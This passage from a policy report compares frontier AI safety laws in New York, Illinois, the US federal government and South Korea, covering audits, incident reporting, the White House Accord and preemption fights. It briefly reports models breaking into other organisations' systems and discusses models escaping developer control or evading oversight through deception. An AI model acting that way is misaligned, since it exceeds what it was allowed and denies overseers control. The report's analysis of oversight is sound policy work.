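The rule-making power could become New York's most important addition. The state legislature expressly allowed the office to consider further reporting or publication duties, including providing information after an incident and delivering safety frameworks to the state. The office might use this power to ask for reports of near misses, which would close part of the gap in the definition of an incident without a new law. But a company could argue in court that the legislature deliberately left near misses out. The power to require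 more information also does not clearly extend to setting a safety standard, and the legislature had just removed one.

Two smaller changes give officials more control. New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while California asks how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording leaves less room for generalities, although the two states' frameworks cover the same ten subjects and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. New York's office must also agree to any schedule for summaries of internal risk other than every three months, while California largely leaves the schedule to the company.

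New York was still building its capacity in late 2026. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Hochul suggested then that the state could also require a "kill switch", which the amended act does not require. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the attorney general had set up a dedicated enforcement unit and that registration had opened.

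### The Illinois law and its auditors

The Illinois bill, SB 315, met little resistance. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, though OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Both votes came before the break-ins of July 2026, so legislators were not reacting to them.

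By then the large developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so most of the Illinois law required little new work from them. As in New York, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The register and fee also follow New York's law, and the whistleblower protections follow California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

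Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the Senate passed, sets conditions for choosing the auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. But the developer selects and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

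The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting notes and copies. These limits are sensible for files that could help someone steal a model, but they could also make it hard for the auditor to compare documents or check a suspicion later.

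The auditor then writes a report that must include:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries and truthful statements
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff real responsibility for compliance
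- the auditors' names, conflicts of interest and methods, and the information they reviewed

The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

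An audit of this kind could have helped with the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex by examining how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the disputed rule in its published framework before the release. Outsiders had to argue about what the framework meant. If the auditor had found a material breach, OpenAI would have had to publish the finding, and the attorney general could have used it to seek a fine.

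However, a company with a weak framework can pass the audit even if its model is dangerous. The EU's code requires outside evaluators to test the model itself, with some exceptions. The Illinois audit also does not directly cover the separate section on reporting incidents, although it does cover whether the company follows its own procedures for responding to them.

State officials may see less than the auditor does. The company must give them the report on request, but it can make the same redactions for trade secrets and security as in the public copy. An official who doubts the auditor's conclusion may therefore need a lawsuit to check it.

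There may also be too few good auditors. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have developed over decades, but frontier AI safety has no standards as settled. Tech Jack Solutions described the market for such audits as early-stage and advised companies to contact auditors early. The delay until 2028 gives auditors time to develop methods, though several generations of models may come out before then.

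### Whether three state laws make a national standard

Hochul said that New York was "setting the national standard", and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) similarly described New York and California as setting de facto rules for the country. The Illinois law strengthened that claim. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, and described the state laws as a push for a "state-driven national framework".

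Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states' laws follow the same template. They define a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk in the same way, so a company can write one framework for all three.

The laws also have effects outside these states. A developer normally offers the same model across the country, and anyone in Texas or Florida can read a framework or audit report that it publishes for Illinois. Where the states' rules differ, companies will often follow the strictest one. From January 2027, a company that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, but the company gains little by waiting once two other governments know.

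Whistleblower protection depends more on where people work. New York's omission of it matters less than it might because, as MultiState notes, most of the major developers are in California.

The three laws differ in deadlines, fees, registration and the agencies that receive reports, but most of these differences are in paperwork. Some lawyers see a patchwork. Wiley calls New York's law "another unique state standard", and Levi and colleagues use the word "patchwork" for all three. But the full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to send the same incident report to three offices. The patchwork argument would be stronger if New York's office wrote rules that conflicted with another state's, or if many more states passed laws with different definitions.

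A more important problem is that the three laws follow a common template and so share the same gaps. None of them bans the release of a dangerous model, makes a company report the theft of a model's parameters if nobody gets hurt, or requires a safety framework from a start-up with almost no sales. New York's original bill would have banned such releases, required companies to report thefts that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and required safety frameworks from such start-ups if they had spent enough on computing. New York gave up this higher standard when it agreed to match California.

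The states also lack a national view of the risks. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to separate offices, and the public can't obtain them, so an official in Illinois may not know that a company gave New York a different account of the same incident. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to start, since its office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

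The three laws set a national standard for what the largest developers must disclose and, from 2028, for outside checks on whether they keep their commitments, but not for how safe a model must be. The disclosure standard depends on Congress and the courts leaving state law in place. The Illinois act allows companies to comply with a future federal law instead, but only if that law requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits.

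## The United States government

President Joe Biden imposed a legal duty on frontier developers almost two years before California did. He used an executive order, which is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and President Donald Trump cancelled it less than 15 months later. Since then, federal officials have relied on voluntary promises from the companies, and Trump has tried to stop the states from making binding rules.

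### The company pledges of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect the parameters of unreleased models against theft, and publish reports on what each major model could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September.

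The pledges about particular models applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. No official could penalise a company for breaking a pledge, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The companies treated the pledges as a stopgap until regulation on the same subjects came into force. SB 53 later made some of them compulsory in California.

### Biden's executive order and the 10^26 threshold

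Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it dealt with other subjects, from immigration to housing, but one section covered "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The order told the Commerce Department to require any company that was developing such a model, or planning to, to report:

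- its training plans, and how it was protecting the training run from tampering
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them
- the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harm

Until the department could write a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure in the California, New York and Illinois laws comes from this order, which gave no reason for choosing it. No model then on the market had used that much compute, so the duty applied only to the next generation of models.

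The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The states copied only the higher threshold, which is partly why their laws don't cover the small, specialised models that Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, it would reach the threshold for a model in:

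10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Actual training is slower, perhaps half that speed. Officials would still have known where a company could train a covered model within a month, even if the company never reported the model itself.

No statute gave Biden power over AI models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure military supplies. One section lets the president demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department had long used this section to survey industries such as semiconductors, so requiring AI companies to report was probably lawful, although critics thought Biden was stretching an emergency power to cover ordinary commercial software. He could not have used the section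 to require companies to make their models safe or to ban them from releasing dangerous ones.

The department began demanding reports in early 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring them every three months. It had not finished the rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day, as his party's platform had promised. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed the threshold, came out about four weeks later.

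The order was strong for a disclosure rule in one respect, because the government would have learned about a model before anyone trained it. But the duty rested on an executive order, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress, just as Biden had created it. The order's threshold lasted longer than the duty because state legislators wrote it into statutes, which a governor can't revoke.

### Attempts to stop the state laws

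After the revocation, no federal rule on frontier AI remained that could conflict with state law. Republicans in Congress nevertheless tried to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. Many state officials of both parties opposed the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the motion. She is a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices.

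The vote came almost three months before Newsom signed SB 53. If the moratorium had passed, California, New York and Illinois would probably have had no enforceable frontier AI laws, and Congress would have put nothing in their place.

Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025, after a second attempt in Congress had failed. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so his order used indirect pressure:

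- The Justice Department had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered onerous, and the states that had them risked losing some federal broadband money.
- Two federal agencies, for communications and for trade, had to consider rules or policies that might override state law.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a federal law to replace state AI rules, leaving some subjects, such as child safety, to the states.

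The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which concerns uses such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk. The order did little to deter states from passing frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it was issued, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

The task force also faced legal obstacles. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost. That ruling weakens the argument that a state may not regulate commerce beyond its borders. The better argument against laws like SB 53 is that they violate free speech by forcing companies to publish statements about contested risks. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated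 certain kinds of content.

xAI used the free-speech argument against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It sued in December 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. AB 2013 is not a frontier AI law, but the ruling was a poor sign for anyone hoping to overturn SB 53 on similar grounds. By late 2026 the three frontier laws were still standing.

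### From voluntary reviews to the White House Accord

The administration did want to see powerful models before their public release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity under which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The details of the framework for early access were confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

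After several developers disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems, Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. An order issued the same day told agencies to use the term, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that this did not change the legal definition of AI.

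The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

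The first version had no dates. The White House published some after a meeting on 3 December, and Stan listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
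| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Some promises are firmer than others. The companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan notes that the companies also have no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no finished audit a year later.

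As written, the Accord improves on the state laws in some ways. It covers training as well as release, and it directly addresses models that break into outside systems, even if no one is hurt. Its auditors should start work a year before Illinois requires any. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and none of the four layers involves publishing the results or sending them to the government.

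The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it a formal version of industry self-regulation. The Accord's text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

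Trump could not have attached fines to the Accord without a statute, and he did not ask Congress for one. State law may make some of the promises more enforceable than he intended. A developer that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and California could fine it.

The deadlines come from a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and one of its aims is to prevent excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). When it began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work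 with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It has not said, however, what it would do to a company that did not report an incident.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026, and by late autumn none had become law. The most detailed was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require licensed outside evaluators, who would have to meet standards, to assess developers for catastrophic risk. In return, it would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

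The Senate moved faster in its rhetoric than in its votes. In September:

- John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, by unanimous consent, but it did not pass, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).
- Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence, though no vote was in sight for his proposal or for Josh Hawley's safety bill, as Stanciuc wrote in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).
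- Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).
- Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought unanimous consent for an AI risk management bill, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

Unanimous consent fails if a single senator objects, so these defeats show little about how many senators supported the bills. The more serious setback was in the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a joint bill, but Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stopped and the committee would not act before the November election.

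### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluation and override the three state laws, but critics found it much weaker.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

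California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same casualty and damage figures to determine what a company must write about and report. Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could act, which is far more demanding. An "imminent" danger may leave no time for a court case. A model that had only shown it could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify until officials found a person about to use it.

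Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. But as Nathan Calvin of Encode noted, the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

The evaluators also drew criticism. They would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Illinois has the same weakness, since it lets developers choose and pay their auditors, but a state can fix its law if auditors prove too lenient. Anthropic's draft would have stopped states from doing so and never let the Commerce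 Department set standards, so any improvement would have needed another act of Congress.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court. A president who could halt any model at will could use that power to punish a company for its politics, and Hashim describes Anthropic as a target of a capricious administration. Judges can guard against this abuse without such a high bar, for example by reviewing a short emergency suspension soon after it begins. Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

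Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft had gone to a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. His objection is reasonable because legislators often start from the text they are given, as New York's did when Hochul sent them a near copy of SB 53.

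### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas could reveal company documents that none of the state laws makes public. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races.

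Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The most likely federal law is therefore one he is willing to sign, and he may want preemption of state laws in exchange for his signature.

### One federal rule or state experiments

The three frontier laws are nearly identical and apply mainly to a few rich companies, so the usual argument for a single federal rule is weak in their case. That argument is that 50 sets of state requirements would be expensive, especially for small companies. This is a real concern for laws on hiring or lending, which affect thousands of businesses.

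A better argument for federal oversight is expertise. Judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified knowledge, which federal agencies have and a state emergency office mostly lacks. A federal office could also compare incidents across the country and deal with foreign governments. In addition, California's legislature influences the models Texans use, although Texans cannot vote for its members.

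Defenders of state law often cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Illinois supports the argument, since it adopted the independent audit that California had dropped, and other states can watch how the audit works. However, the three states mostly copied one another, so they are testing only a few differences. They also keep most of the results confidential, which makes it harder for others to learn from them.

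The federal record is the strongest reason to keep the state laws for now. The only binding federal duty on frontier developers was revoked in a day, and its replacements depend on companies cooperating voluntarily. A federal law would be harder to revoke than Biden's order, but a weak one could be worse than none if it blocked stronger state rules, as the early federal warning on cigarettes did. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

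Congress could combine uniform rules with state experiments by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, as it has done in parts of environmental law. If it insists on one rule for everyone, it could keep the state laws in force until federal standards are ready and at least as strict, so that developers always have some binding duty.

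## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, nine months before Newsom signed SB 53. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it supports the AI industry or regulates particular uses of AI, but Article 32 places safety duties on developers of the largest models.

### Why the Assembly acted early

The Assembly voted on the bill about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and twelve days after impeaching him. Both main parties still supported the bill, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. It combined 19 earlier bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

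Industrial policy was the main motive. A bill from the previous Assembly, translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), called AI a top policy task for "national survival" and noted that the EU, the United States and China were already investing heavily and building legal foundations. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a paper from a state research institute, 양 (2025) observed that law usually lags behind technology. Governments had moved early on AI, however, to promote it and because its side effects might be unprecedented. 양 judged that the Korean Act mixed European protection of rights with American promotion of industry and leaned towards industry.

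Deepfakes were a more immediate concern. In the summer of 2024, Koreans learned of Telegram groups where users shared fake pornographic images of classmates and colleagues. 진 and 김 (2024), writing for a state technology institute a week before the vote, listed deepfake sex crimes and AI-based phishing among new security threats. The Act's labelling rules therefore responded to a harm that was already happening.

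Catastrophic risk seems to have played a small part in the Act's passage. On the day of the vote, the opening summary of the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) listed support for industry, new public bodies (including a safety institute), and rules to build trust in "high-impact" and generative AI. It did not mention the duties for the largest models. Some scholars wanted a law on safety grounds. *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스*, a Korean law paper, called safety "a must, not an option", but it recommended explanations of AI decisions and monitoring by citizens' groups, which would do little about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

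Officials also valued being early, and when the Act took effect they described its frontier duties as a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). But the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, and SB 53 had taken effect three weeks before the Act. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, was more modest, telling reporters that the Act had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion.

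### The four parts of the Act

| Part | Articles | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Support for industry | 13–26 | Research, training data, data centres, start-ups and skilled workers |
| Labelling | 31 | Notice that a service uses AI, and labels on AI-generated content |
| Safety of the largest models | 32 | Risk management, incident response and reports to the ministry |
| High-impact uses | 33–35 | Checks on AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending |

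The Act's table of contents lists 17 articles on supporting industry, including three that legislators added later, and one on the safety of the largest models (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

The high-impact rules resemble the EU's rules for high-risk systems. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists areas that include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices and loan assessments. A company first checks whether its system operates in one of these areas, then whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. According to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system usually does not count as high-impact if a qualified employee properly reviews the output and makes the final decision, but it probably does if the employee merely approves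 whatever the system recommends. Companies with high-impact systems must manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. In January 2026 the government believed no service in the country was high-impact, though it expected highly autonomous vehicles might be.

The Act's labelling rules require deepfakes to carry a label that people can recognise. Other AI-generated content can carry an invisible mark that only software can read.

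### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect (Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) gives the date). Under the decree, a model must meet three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total.
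- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The ministry considered the American threshold when it chose the compute figure. But compute alone is enough in California, and in the EU it creates a presumption, whereas a Korean regulator must find that a model meets all three conditions. Because the second condition requires a model to be state of the art, the law stops covering older models as better ones appear, so it won't gradually spread to ordinary models as a fixed compute threshold does. The drawback is that an older model loses coverage even if it is still dangerous.

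The duties fall on the company that trained the model. Another company can take them on by changing the model substantially, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that alters its risks or by building it into a high-impact system. Eichen uses the decree and the ministry's guidelines to describe what the developer must then do.

1. **Identify risks.** The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security flaws and possible misuse, using research, past incidents and adversarial testing. It updates the record every quarter.
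2. **Assess them.** A group from several disciplines, independent of the development, business and marketing teams, judges how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is.
3. **Reduce them.** The developer deals with the worst and likeliest risks first. Plans for more serious risks need stricter approval, and the group repeats its assessment afterwards to see whether the measures worked.
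4. **Prepare for incidents.** The developer defines what counts as a safety incident, monitors for early signs, trains its staff and sets up a response team that is independent of business interests.
5. **Report to the ministry.** The developer files documents on its risk management and incident response within three months of determining that a model meets the conditions. It has one month to file again if a modification raises the risk or it discovers a new one.

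These steps apply from the model's design to its retirement. They are more specific than those in SB 53, which, for example, does not require an independent assessment group. But Korea, like California, sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back, and developers do not need the ministry's approval to release one. The filing could also arrive well after the model has gone on sale.

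A developer must tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident, describe its response within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15. The draft rules of September 2025 had allowed seven days for a report, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Incidents include a major malfunction or loss of control with a significant effect on public safety, so a developer might have to report a model that escaped its control even if nobody was hurt. In California, a developer would usually have to report such an escape only if it caused death or injury. Much of the detail in the Korean rules comes from guidelines, which interpret the law but do not bind companies or courts.

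**Local representatives.** Most developers of frontier models are foreign, and the ministry needs someone in Korea to deal with. A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a representative there if it meets any of these conditions, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out:

- It had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year.
- It earned at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services in that year.
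- It averaged more than a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The representative submits the company's safety results and helps it comply with the high-impact rules.

### Whether any model meets the threshold

When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model, Korean or foreign, met all three conditions. Jie's report does not explain why. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had passed the 10^26 FLOP threshold eleven months earlier. Officials must have either doubted such estimates or decided that the models above the threshold were no longer state of the art or not dangerous enough.

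The ministry does not appear to have named a qualifying model since then, but the January view became hard to defend during 2026 because at least one model now probably meets all three conditions. In July, President Lee Jae-myung told ministers to prepare for losing access to Anthropic's Mythos, whose export the US government had restricted. *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* (서, 2026) described Mythos as able to find software flaws and plan break-ins at an expert's level. Such a model is state of the art and could plainly affect public safety. Compute is the remaining condition, and Epoch AI's projections suggest that many models now meet it.

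Korean developers are unlikely to have one. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said at the same meeting that the government was lending each company in its national AI project 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that a model like Mythos would take about 10,000. A B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 753 chips would need:

10^26 ÷ (753 × 1.125 × 10^15) ≈ 1.2 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.7 years

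With 10,000 chips, the same run would take a little over 100 days. For now, Article 32 places almost no burden on Korean companies, and most of their complaints concern other parts of the Act, though that could change if Bae gets the chips.

### Fines, the grace period and amendments

The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. According to IAPP, the ministry can impose it on a company that fails to tell users about AI, fails to appoint a representative, or disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that never files its risk assessment would pay nothing unless it also ignored an order. For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of that revenue. The fine itself is unlikely to deter anyone, but an order could embarrass a company that wants Korean customers.

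The ministry promised not to impose even this fine for at least a year, until 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend this grace period. In the meantime, the ministry would advise companies through a help desk and investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the country, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this period, though Shin & Kim understand the promise to cover those too.

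The 2026 amendments mostly helped industry. From 21 July, public bodies had to consider AI products first when buying, and people who struggle to use AI became eligible for support (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). An October amendment requires publicly funded projects to share their training data through a national hub (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026).

Legislators also proposed stricter rules. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) surveys nine amendment bills they introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party wanted the state to designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, because he considered the existing system inadequate for high-risk models. Designation would let officials act without waiting for a developer to decide that its own model qualifies. Kim Hyun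 of the ruling Democratic Party proposed that companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

In November, the presidential council on AI strategy decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Defence and security, which the Act does not cover, will get a separate law instead.

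### Criticism from industry and civil society

Industry's main complaint is that companies can't tell which rules apply to them. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, wanted the decree to separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that use it in their services. The final rules did much of this and let a company rely on the developer's safety measures if it has not materially changed the system. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) called compute thresholds blunt and objected to rules that reward paperwork over performance. The decree's other two conditions make the threshold less blunt, but the objection about paperwork has some merit, because a developer can file every document on time and still release a dangerous model.

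The uncertainty persisted after the Act took effect. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won asked whether "high-impact" covers insurance pricing or automated investing as well as loans (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang also noted that the Act applies to companies that "provide" AI. A bank that assesses loans with its own software could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so doesn't have to tell applicants about the software. A frontier developer could make a similar argument about a model it uses only internally. If it succeeded, there would be a serious gap in Article 32.

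Civil society groups think the Act does too little for people affected by AI. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* gives the example of Hyundai Steel, which put robot patrol dogs in a factory in 2025. Critics called them a tool for monitoring workers, but the draft rules generally left out surveillance that does not directly threaten life or physical safety. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said at the November seminar that the Act also doesn't do enough to address compensation or how developers and operators should share the blame when an AI agent causes harm. Jeong wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, but warned against adding rules before assessing their costs and benefits.

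The government has answered both sides by calling the Act a starting point. Kim Kyeong-man said the Act's purpose was to let people use AI with trust, and that the help desk would work through smaller companies' problems. In September the ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI to make the criteria clearer, as 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reported. Clearer guidelines may help companies, but they do not give an injured person a new way to get compensation.

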